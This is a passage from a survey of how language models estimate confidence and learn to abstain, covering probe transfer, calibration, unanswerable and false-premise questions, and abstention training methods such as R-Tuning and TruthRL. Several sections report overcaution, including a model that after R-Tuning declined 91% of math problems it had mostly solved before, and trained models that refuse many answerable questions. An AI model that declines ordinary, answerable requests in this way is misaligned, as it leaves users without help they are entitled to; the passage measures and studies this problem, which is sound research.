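| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2, hidden state only | Llama 2, with added inputs | Mistral, hidden state only | Mistral, with added inputs |
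|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.80 | – | 0.82 | – |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.80 | – | 0.83 | – |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande | SQuAD | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Winogrande | Winogrande | 0.78 | – | 0.85 | – |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
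| SQuAD | Winogrande | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Without the added inputs, probes kept much of their ranking ability when moved between fact and reading datasets, but little when moved to or from common-sense datasets. In those cases, the Llama 2 results were close to chance. In a plot of the hidden states, the fact and reading datasets were also near each other, and the common-sense ones were farther away. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes transfer between tasks that require similar skills.

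The added inputs improved every transfer in the table. The gains were largest between facts and reading, where the probe did almost as well as one trained on the test dataset. The added inputs helped less reliably on multiple-choice questions. In four of the six transfers between single datasets with Llama 2, the probe was trained or tested on SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. The added inputs lowered ROC-AUC in three of these four.

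An analysis of the forests suggests why. In most of them, the added inputs influenced the score more than any single number in the hidden state did, but this was not true of the Llama 2 forest trained on SWAG. Ha and Vo expected that keeping only the 300 of 4,096 hidden-state numbers most closely related to correctness would give the added inputs more weight and so increase their benefit. The benefit grew in the expected order, from five layers to one layer to 300 numbers, in 24 of 36 transfers.

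It is less clear how much the hidden state contributes once probabilities and entropies are included. These need no training on a particular dataset, so they may account for most of the performance on the new questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues' best trained score likewise combined activations with the answer's probability.

These tests also showed that a probe could rank answers fairly well on a new dataset even when its threshold worked poorly there. With Mistral, a probe trained on MMLU's exam questions had a ROC-AUC of 0.73 on RACE, not far below the 0.79 of a probe trained on RACE itself. With the threshold at 0.5, however, the MMLU probe correctly classified only 59% of the answers as right or wrong, compared with 72% for the RACE probe.

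### Calibration and the difficulty of the new questions

The Gemma probe's scores were too low by 0.22 on average, even on familiar questions. This was partly because its training gave right answers less weight than wrong ones. SQuAD's more lenient grading of test questions added to the error, and had also affected the 2020 results. A rescaling fitted to graded answers cut the error to 0.006.

No single rescaling could correct the scores on all six new datasets, for the same reason that none could correct MaxProb on a mixture. The published figures imply that answers with a score below 0.5 were right about 57% of the time on TextbookQA but about 38% on DROP.

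*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores read from inside models across facts and mathematics. Its linear probes use only the question to predict how often the model would answer correctly in 100 attempts. The paper measures the probes' error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of correct answers. A perfect probe scores 0, and always predicting 50% scores at most 0.25.

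| Trained on | Tested on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | TriviaQA | 0.334 | 0.426 | 0.569 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | TriviaQA | 0.292 | 0.216 | 0.257 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | SimpleQA | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | SimpleQA | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.089 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | SimpleQA | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.863 |
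| MATH (mathematics) | MATH | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | MATH | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.028 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well between datasets of the same kind, especially in mathematics, but unreliably between different kinds. For example, probes trained on GSM8K's school math problems kept predicting success on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, even though the models got more than 93% of the GSM8K problems right and less than 4% of the SimpleQA questions.

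Transfer between datasets of the same kind depends heavily on difficulty. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both test memory for facts, yet probes trained on SimpleQA did worse on TriviaQA than a constant prediction of 50% would have. This is probably because nearly every SimpleQA answer was wrong, so the probes learned to give low scores to almost everything, while the models got between 49% and 65% of the TriviaQA questions right. Transfer from TriviaQA to SimpleQA looks better, but a developer who knew each model's average accuracy on SimpleQA would have had a smaller error by predicting that average for every question.

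Each model has similar accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, at least 83% on both, so a probe that predicts success for most questions will have a small error on either dataset. A low Brier score when a probe is moved from one to the other is therefore weak evidence that it can identify the problems the model will get wrong. With gpt-oss-20b, the TriviaQA probe even had a lower Brier score on MATH than the GSM8K probe. These transfer tests measured only the Brier score, which doesn't separate ranking from calibration.

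Kale's experiment reduced the effect of difficulty by choosing questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any dataset. It covered facts, logic and mathematics, and measured the average gap between score and accuracy. The figures below are for question-only probes with 500 training examples, averaged over five models.

| Test questions | Probe trained on grades | Probe trained to imitate an after-answer probe |
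|---|---|---|
| same dataset as in training | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| other dataset of the same kind | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| other kind | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Calibration was much worse between kinds than within a kind, and more training examples didn't reliably improve it. The imitating probe had a consistent advantage within each kind at this training size, but not between kinds, where its error at 300 and 400 examples was larger than the ordinary probe's.

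But the errors within a kind are not small either. Right answers made up between 35% and 65% of each dataset, so always predicting 50% would have been off by at most 0.15. Every average error in the table is higher than that, including those for the training dataset. The probes may still be useful for choosing which questions to answer, because their scores can rank answers and a constant prediction can't, but a developer shouldn't read those scores as probabilities.

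### Training on several kinds of question

Training probes on more kinds of question has given mixed results on kinds they have not seen. Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. On those two datasets, the mixed probes did about as well as probes trained on each one alone. For all three models, the mixed probes had smaller errors than probes trained on either dataset alone on AIME, a set of harder competition problems, but did worse than the GSM8K probes on MATH. Ha and Vo found that training on two datasets instead of one usually made little difference to the ranking on a third.

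In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used a much broader mix of data. They collected 347,496 answers from six open reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. They trained the calibrators on ten datasets covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning, and tested them on six other datasets from the same fields.

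The best average ROC-AUC was only 0.67, from a text encoder that used the whole written solution and no hidden states. The best method based on hidden states reached 0.66, and the models' own stated confidence reached 0.60. Elaborate networks that represented the links between reasoning steps scored 0.656, barely better than the 0.653 of a simple network that processed the hidden states in order.

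Here text did slightly better than hidden states, the reverse of Alves and Vermeersch's result. A written solution of hundreds or thousands of words gives a text calibrator far more information than a short answer copied from a passage. The hidden-state methods had to condense each stretch of reasoning into one list of numbers.

Every test dataset was new to the calibrators, so the low figures may reflect the difficulty of judging long solutions as much as the change of dataset. Training on questions from the same field did not guarantee good calibration. The ten training datasets included 1,000 questions from MedQA, and both MedQA and MedMCQA consist of medical exam questions. Yet on MedMCQA, nearly every method's calibration curve was almost flat, so answers with high scores were little more likely to be right than answers with low ones.

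## Unanswerable questions, false premises and missing knowledge as different reasons to abstain

Nearly all the experiments described so far used questions with a known right answer, and the confidence score had to predict whether the system would find it. Users also ask questions that have no right answer, or that can't be answered from the information they supply. Any definite answer to such a question is a mistake or a lucky guess, even when the subject is familiar. Scores that predict a model's ordinary errors detect these questions poorly, and a rule trained on one type of unanswerable question often misses another.

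### Eight reasons and six scenarios

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones a model should abstain from, and sorts them into six scenarios. The table divides the reasons for abstaining slightly more finely. Its last column gives the results expected from how confidence scores work.

| Reason | Example | Scenario in AbstentionBench | Is a low score likely? |
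|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | On what day did Charles Darwin's eldest son die? | none | Usually, because many dates look about equally likely |
| Nobody knows | Is there intelligent life on other planets? | Answer Unknown | Only if the model has no stock reply |
| The passage lacks the answer | "Ana studied in Lima." Where was Ana born? | Underspecified Context | Not if one phrase in the passage looks like an answer |
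| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | False Premise | No, because the date of his only prize seems to fit |
| Missing context | Tickets cost £12 each. How much will my family pay? | Underspecified Context | Not if the model assumes a typical family |
| Unclear intent | When did the film *Titanic* come out? | Underspecified Intent | Not if one of the films is much better known |
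| Stale answer | Who is the prime minister of Japan? | Stale | No, because the older texts agree with each other |
| Matter of opinion | Is tea better than coffee? | Subjective | Not if the model consistently takes one side |

AbstentionBench has no scenario for ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge, although these gaps are the main concern of selective question answering. The Stale scenario comes closest, since it covers facts that changed after the model's training. A single scenario covers both questions whose passage lacks the answer and questions with missing details, because more context would make either kind answerable. Questions in the Answer Unknown scenario would remain unanswerable even with more context.

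Different reasons to abstain also require different replies. A web search might find the date of a death or the current prime minister, but it can't answer a question whose answer nobody knows. The *Titanic* question needs a follow-up question or a list of films, and the Einstein question needs a correction. Kirichenko and colleagues count all of these replies as abstention. A low confidence score can make a system withhold its answer, but it doesn't indicate which reply would help the user.

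Some questions labeled unanswerable later become answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated dataset about current affairs, and marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between them. A model trained later may have learned the new answer, and should then give it. Labels for questions about future events and unsolved problems go out of date in the same way.

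### Why a model can be confident when no answer is right

MaxProb compares candidate answers with one another, not with the possibility that all of them are wrong. Suppose a reading model considers three spans of the passage "Ana studied in Lima" and gives them these raw outputs:

| Span | Where did Ana study? | Where was Ana born? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | 9 | 3 |
| Ana | 6 | 0 |
| studied | 5 | −1 |

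Every output is 6 lower for the second question, but the softmax depends only on the differences between outputs:

P(Lima) = e^9 / (e^9 + e^6 + e^5) = e^3 / (e^3 + e^0 + e^(−1)) = 0.94

MaxProb is therefore 0.94 for both questions. A model trained only on answerable questions can learn to pick the one span of the right type, which works as long as an answer exists. Kamath and colleagues found signs of this shortcut when they examined 100 HotpotQA questions that their model had answered correctly but their calibrator had scored too low. For 65% of these questions, the right answer was the only span that could plausibly fit, so the model may have found it without combining the facts as the question required.

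A language model can give answers outside a fixed list of spans, but it can also fill in whatever a question leaves out. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi et al., 2026) describes failed abstention as a model interpreting the user's question *q* as *q\** and drawing its answer from P(answer | *q\**). That probability can be high even when *q\** is not what the user asked. For the ticket question, a model that assumes a family of four can be almost certain of £48.

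In one example from Gourabathina and colleagues, a grandson and a grandfather try to book a taxi by phone. The question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone, and the text gives no clue. When they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reconstruct the question from its own reasoning, it produced a question about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which a stereotype is enough to answer.

They also tested five existing abstention methods on four models and measured the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain. With a threshold on token probability, this share was 14 to 18 percentage points lower on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on other datasets from the same field. Each field had only one such dataset, so other differences between the datasets may account for part of the gap. The gap was 3 to 7 points with their own method, which abstains when the reconstructed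 question differs from the original. The smaller gap is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

A false premise can mislead a model that has the knowledge to reject it. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) defines a false-premise question as one that asks for the missing part of a statement that rests on an untrue assumption. "How many eyes does the sun have?" is an example because it assumes that the sun has eyes, while "Does the sun have eyes?" does not. The language models in that study could usually judge the underlying assumption correctly, yet failed on questions that relied on it. Testing only what a model knows about a subject would therefore not reveal this error.

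### Questions that the passage does not answer

SQuAD 2.0 is the best-known dataset of unanswerable reading questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) built it in *Know What You Don't Know* by adding over 50,000 questions to the original SQuAD. Paid workers wrote these questions to look answerable from a passage that lacked the answer. A strong system of the time had an F1 score of 86% on the original SQuAD but 66% on SQuAD 2.0. F1 here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

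Kamath and colleagues (2020) used SQuAD 2.0 to test whether recognizing unanswerable questions is the same skill as predicting one's own errors. They trained the reading model on SQuAD 2.0 instead of SQuAD and repeated the selective answering test on mixed domains. The area under the risk-coverage curve barely changed, going from 0.1847 to 0.1838 with the calibrator and from 0.2054 to 0.2081 with MaxProb. However, every question in this test had an answer in its passage, so the training could help only by improving the ranking of ordinary answers.

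Kamath and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment. They kept the model trained on the original SQuAD and treated any question with a confidence score below a threshold as unanswerable. On 4,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, the calibrator gave the right result 54.0% of the time and MaxProb 53.1%, even with thresholds chosen to maximize this figure. The majority baseline, which amounts to declaring every question unanswerable, scored 48.9%. A perfect detector would have scored about 90% if the model answered the remaining questions as accurately as it answered ordinary SQuAD questions. The calibrator thus achieved only about an eighth of the possible improvement over the baseline.

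This result shows that learning one skill doesn't automatically teach a calibrator the other. A single rule might still be able to learn both, since this calibrator saw no unanswerable questions in training. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones, so they can't be identified by passage length or an unfamiliar style.

Training a model on unanswerable questions teaches it to recognize similar ones, but it may not recognize them as well in a new domain. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on simple questions about single sentences from a corpus annotated with events. Some sentences contained nothing of the right type, such as a sentence that mentions no time when the question asks for the date of an arrest. Others contained a plausible but wrong answer, such as a place unrelated to the event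 in the question.

They also tried training the model on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, before SQuAD 2.0. MNLI's three labels are "implies," "contradicts" and "neither." In one version of the experiment, they merged "implies" and "neither" into a single label. The first three result columns give abstention recall, and the last gives F1 on answerable questions.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | New domain, no candidate | New domain, tempting candidate | New domain, answerable |
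|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78% | 28% | 21% | 62% |
| three-label inference, then SQuAD 2.0 | 79% | 76% | 46% | 72% |
| two-label inference, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 26% | 78% |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 answered more than 70% of the easiest unanswerable questions in the new domain. Three-label training helped most, probably because a model learns from the third label to recognize when a text does not settle a question. A developer testing only on SQuAD 2.0 would have picked the two-label version, which scored slightly better there. The new test had only about 250 questions of each type, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

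One reason for the poor transfer may be that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions contain recognizable patterns. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites an earlier analysis that found many of them easy to detect because they jumbled names, strayed from the topic or rested on false premises. Language models later outscored people on these questions, but according to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), unanswerable questions that arose more naturally remained difficult.

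A language model doesn't always need to abstain when the passage lacks the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a modified version of Natural Questions because a model could answer many of its supposedly unanswerable questions without any passage. Whether a model should answer such questions depends on whether the user wants the best available answer or only what the document supports.

### Known unknowns and false premises

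Other datasets contain questions that nobody can answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the SelfAware dataset from questions on websites such as Quora. They kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable and added 2,337 similar answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were matters of preference, 25 were open scientific questions and 23 were philosophical. The rest were about an imagined future or had too many variables.

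SelfAware differs from selective question answering in how it treats questions that are answerable but that the model would get wrong. A selective system should decline these questions, but SelfAware counts each abstention on them as an error. They may be common, since GPT-4 correctly answered only 43% of the questions labelled answerable in a small sample. The labels are also open to dispute. Two volunteers who judged 100 of the questions averaged an F1 of 85%, where F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions they caught with the share of their "unanswerable" verdicts that matched the labels.

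*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that separating SelfAware's two groups tests reading comprehension, because a model can tell from the wording that a question is philosophical without assessing its own knowledge. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likewise puts such questions in a separate class, unknown to every model.

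The Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ) dataset labels the reasons its questions are unanswerable. For *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues paid workers to write 3,437 unanswerable questions and explain why each answer is unknown. The questions fall into six categories: future events, unsolved problems, controversies, false assumptions, ambiguous questions and counterfactuals. Kirichenko and colleagues assigned the first five to their scenarios but left out the counterfactuals. Someone who asks a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence, may well want speculation. Kirichenko and colleagues also left out SelfAware because its questions cover several scenarios and have no labels to separate them.

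False-premise datasets differ in how much knowledge a model needs to spot the false premise. Many premises in FalseQA, the dataset from *Won't Get Fooled Again*, are plainly absurd. According to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), FalseQA has 4,730 questions, half with false premises and half with sound premises from the same templates. This pairing makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognizing a style of question.

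*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) instead used questions from online forums and found false presuppositions in 25% of them. The question-answering systems it tested were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but struggled to judge whether it was true, largely because they had trouble finding relevant evidence. Recognizing a false premise in these questions is therefore partly a problem of missing knowledge. AbstentionBench includes a third dataset of this kind, (QA)², whose questions rest on doubtful assumptions.

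### Directions inside a model that control abstention

If a model handled every reason for abstaining through the same internal mechanism, a rule that used this mechanism might carry over from one reason to another. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They compared ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and unsafe requests in four steps:

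1. They wrote pairs of questions from the same template, so that a model should answer one and decline the other. For missing knowledge, one example asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its partner asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist.
2. They ran 64 pairs for each reason through the model and saved the hidden state at the last token in each layer.
3. They averaged the hidden states of the questions to decline and, separately, of the questions to answer.
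4. They subtracted the second average from the first and scaled the result to length 1.

In symbols, the abstention direction is

**r** = (**a**_decline − **a**_answer) / ‖**a**_decline − **a**_answer‖

where each **a** is an average. While the model processed new questions, Itai and colleagues changed its hidden state from **x** to **x** + *m***r**. A positive *m* should make abstention more likely and a negative *m* less likely.

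The test used 128 new pairs for each reason, and another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. In some middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding the direction with *m* = 16 increased abstention on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things. The model already declined every unsafe request, so its abstention rate there couldn't rise. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention for all three reasons. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect.

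For all three reasons to abstain, adding a direction also made the model decline more questions it should have answered. The intervention can therefore shift how readily a model answers, much as changing the threshold does, but this doesn't make the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

The three directions overlap only slightly. Itai and colleagues measured the overlap as the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the most effective directions in Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These values are still well above chance, since the cosines between these directions and random ones stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

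Even this small overlap affected abstention. In one case, the model at first didn't recall a fictional film character and expressed uncertainty about who had played her. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it named a made-up actress. Changing the safety or missing-knowledge direction affected abstention for both other reasons, while changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention for missing knowledge but not for safety.

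Itai and colleagues also describe two related 2026 studies. Son and colleagues found that refusals based on safety and on missing knowledge had a larger common component, with differences emerging mainly in late layers. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but adding any of them produced a similar trade-off between correct and excessive refusals.

Itai and colleagues used the same procedure to produce their test questions and the questions for computing the directions, so the experiment provides no evidence about a new domain. Its version of missing knowledge is also narrow. A question about the author of a nonexistent novel has a false premise, and the direction may reflect an unfamiliar name more than a gap in knowledge about something real. It might not detect missing knowledge in the question about Darwin's son, where every name is familiar and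 only the date is missing.

Researchers can also mistake the start of a refusal for a sign of missing knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for "don't know" replies in Qwen3-1.7B mostly detected their opening words, which usually mentioned the model's 2023 knowledge cutoff. That signal came from late layers, while Itai and colleagues' interventions worked best in middle layers, so the finding may not apply to their directions. Itai and colleagues leave open what those directions represent.

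### Whether a rule for one reason works for another

Training on one collection of unanswerable questions can help a model with another collection if the questions in both are unanswerable for similar reasons. Amayuelas and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on KUQ and tested them on SelfAware. The 13-billion-parameter chat model's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.74, but the 7-billion-parameter chat model's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. This was a fairly easy test of transfer because both datasets include open scientific questions, predictions and matters of opinion, and take their answerable questions from the same three sources.

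A broader mix of training gave less consistent results. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open series of models, through successive stages of training. Abstention recall generally improved in the first two stages for most scenarios but fell for questions with missing context. They suggest the training data contained too few such questions.

Probes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In Son and colleagues' study, probes trained on safety refusals detected refusals due to missing knowledge better than probes trained on missing-knowledge refusals detected safety refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that two reasons for abstaining are interchangeable just because a probe transfers from one to the other.

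The evidence supports limited transfer between reasons to abstain that show up in similar wording, such as words about the future or a request for an opinion. It gives little support for using a detector of such questions to find facts that a model doesn't know, since a question about an obscure fact can have ordinary wording. A confidence score may catch the obscure fact but miss the false premise in a question about Einstein's second Nobel Prize. A developer who expects both unknown facts and false premises should test them separately, and include answerable questions of the same style in each test to detect over-abstention.

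## Language models trained to say that they do not know

The thresholds, calibrators and probes described so far leave the answering model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to write "I don't know." Such training usually makes a model more cautious on questions like those in its training data. On other questions, some trained models have been usefully cautious, while others have declined to answer nearly all questions or almost none.

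### Relabelling the questions that a model gets wrong

Two methods from 2023, R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty, introduced the supervised recipe. It uses the model's own failures to decide what it should decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran their version of R-Tuning as follows:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
2. If none of the 256 answers is right, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know."
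3. Keep the correct answer for every other question.
4. Train the model to reproduce these targets.

A question counts as known if even one answer in 256 is right, so the method trains the model to answer many questions that it almost always gets wrong. The labels are also based on what the model could answer before training, so they go out of date as training changes this.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested on three other factual datasets and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The GSM8K result is the clearest case of over-abstention caused by training. Before training, the model got 83% of the problems right and declined 0.7%. After R-Tuning, it got 2.4% right and declined 91.3%. Since it then answered fewer than 9% of the problems, it must have declined many that it had previously solved, amounting to at least 74% of the whole set.

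### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL, proposed by Wei and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is a penalty of *k* = 1, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above one half.

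The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantage of an abstention in three invented groups of four replies. The two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for any other reply, including an abstention.

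| The four replies | Advantage of abstaining, two-way reward | Advantage of abstaining, TruthRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| one abstention, three wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| one right, one abstention, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| three right, one abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With the two-way reward, an abstention never gains anything, even when all the other replies are wrong. With TruthRL's reward, the model learns to abstain on questions it mostly gets wrong and answer those it mostly gets right. TruthRL needs no fixed list of unknown questions, because it compares the model's current replies.

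The next table converts Wei and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory, into coverage and risk.

| Dataset | Untrained: coverage, risk | R-Tuning: coverage, risk | TruthRL: coverage, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training domain) | 85%, 53% | 65%, 60% | 55%, 30% |
| Natural Questions | 93%, 53% | 68%, 62% | 75%, 41% |
| HotpotQA | 88%, 61% | 50%, 54% | 52%, 36% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 75%, 86% | 30%, 85% | 24%, 66% |

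R-Tuning made this model answer fewer questions, yet a larger share of its answers were wrong on CRAG and Natural Questions. It correctly answered 26% of all Natural Questions questions, down from 44%. TruthRL lowered risk on every dataset, and the share of all questions the model got right fell by at most 2.3 points on any dataset. The drop was larger for Qwen2.5-7B, from 28% to 24% on Natural Questions and from 8% to 4% on MuSiQue.

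All four datasets test factual knowledge, so the table shows transfer between similar domains. GSM8K, a set of math word problems, is a harder test of transfer. TruthRL raised the share of right answers on it from 83.0% to 84.6% and cut wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7%, which Wei and colleagues cite as evidence of generalization beyond the training domain. But the model declined to answer only 2.7% of the problems. Its abstention recall was therefore at most 18%, and that assumes it would have gotten all of the declined problems wrong. The training did not hurt the model's performance in mathematics, but it taught the model little about when to abstain there.

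### How ordinary reinforcement training removes abstention

Developers often train reasoning models with rewards that, like the two-way reward above, count an abstention as a failure. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that models trained in the ordinary way in most cases refused fewer than 10% of unanswerable questions, and in some cases only about 1%. Refusal rates were low both on SelfAware's questions without known answers and on math problems with no solution.

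Wei and colleagues' experiment shows the same effect with a before-and-after comparison. Training Llama with the two-way reward raised the share of CRAG questions it got right from 40% to 43%, which would look like an improvement to a developer who measured only accuracy. But it also raised coverage from 85% to 100% and risk from 53% to 57%.

Song and colleagues largely reversed the effect by making 10% of the training questions unanswerable math problems. On a separate set of human-written unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 81%. They also report more refusals outside mathematics, usually with a modest loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

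### Training on questions that have no answer

A model that learns to decline unanswerable questions may not learn to decline answerable questions that are too hard for it. Whether it does depends on the reward, and two 2026 studies used rewards that differ from TruthRL's in this respect.

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, each given to the model with a long passage. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The right response is "No Answer" because she had divorced in 1965. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain and then explain what information was missing. The table omits the points both studies give for correct formatting.

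| Reply | TruthRL | TimeQA training | Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right answer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| wrong answer to an answerable question | −1 | 0, plus credit for shared words | 0 |
| abstention on an answerable question | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| answer to an unanswerable question | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| abstention on an unanswerable question | 0 | 1 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation |

Suppose a model can tell that a question has an answer but has only a 10% chance of getting it right. TruthRL's reward favors abstaining, since guessing earns −0.8 points on average. The other two rewards favor guessing. Abstain-R1, for example, gives 0.1 points on average for guessing and deducts one point for abstaining. These two rewards therefore train a model to recognize flawed questions, but not to abstain when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know.

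#### From dated questions to other questions

Zhou and colleagues tested their models on three datasets that don't require reasoning about time, each with some questions for which "No Answer" is correct. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation. MMLU and SQuAD 2.0 appeared in earlier sections. Each cell in the table gives abstention recall, then the number of answerable questions that the model declined to answer. The trained models all learned from the easier half of TimeQA.

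| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 15%, 267 | 8%, 103 | 83%, 1,047 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 18%, 161 | 12%, 133 | 69%, 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement | 2%, 1 | 3%, 1 | 1%, 4 |
| 7B, untrained | 3%, 44 | 7%, 60 | 13%, 19 |
| 7B, supervised | 14%, 134 | 17%, 92 | 69%, 330 |

Reinforcement training nearly eliminated abstention on all three datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, where the 1.5B model's abstention recall was 83% before any training. The same training had increased correct abstention on the easy TimeQA questions, but on the hard ones it made the model answer more questions that it should have declined.

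Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize. That is fair for reinforcement training, but their supervised 7B model is a partial exception. Its recall on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 13% to 69%, and three-quarters of its abstentions there were correct. Like TimeQA, SQuAD 2.0 requires the model to notice when a passage doesn't support an answer. On MMLU and HellaSwag, its recall stayed below 20%, and more than two-thirds of its abstentions were on answerable questions. Zhou and colleagues write that supervised training on the easy questions consistently increased correct abstentions, but the 1.5B model made fewer correct abstentions on SQuAD 2.0 after this training.

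One difficulty was choosing what share of the training questions should be unanswerable. Only 12.4% of the easy TimeQA questions are unanswerable, and with that share the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model abstained on every question. Song and colleagues needed only 10%, so no single share works for every dataset and reward.

#### From a broad mix to exams, music and rare facts

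Liang and colleagues used much broader training data. They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples from 12 of AbstentionBench's datasets, which cover false premises, medical cases, reading, moral questions and more. They then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of which had no solution. Their own test set, Abstain-Test, draws mostly on the same 12 datasets, so it doesn't measure transfer. None of the other tests in the table were used in training, and three of them are multiple-choice.

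| Test | Abstention recall, before → after | Answerable questions declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9% → 68% | 19% → 20% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |
| PopQA (facts, many obscure) | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% |
| South Indian classical music | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% |
| SelfAware | 82% → 91% | not reported |

Of the tests not used in training, only PopQA shows a large gain with few additional false refusals. On the music questions, recall rose by 6 points and false refusals by 4, so the model became slightly more cautious in general but not much better at choosing which questions to decline. There was also a gain on SelfAware, but no check for over-abstention, and its unanswerable questions resemble those in the Known-Unknown Questions dataset, one of the 12 training sources. Training did not change recall on MMLU, although Liang and colleagues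 describe an increase in their text.

The model got only about 20% of the answerable music questions right, so many of its refusals there probably prevented errors and don't count as over-abstention.

Further experiments on Abstain-Test show that the reward directly affects how often the model declines to answer. Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model's recall rose to 82%, but it declined 36% of answerable questions, and the share it got right fell from 57% to 46%. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, the model rarely declined questions of either kind. It declined only 0.5% of answerable questions and got 68% of them right, but its recall was 4%, lower than before training.

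Prompting without training also achieved much of the gain on Abstain-Test. Five worked examples in the prompt, including one unanswerable question, raised the untrained model's recall from 9% to 59%, but the model then declined 23% of the answerable questions.

### Learning to abstain from problems that are too hard

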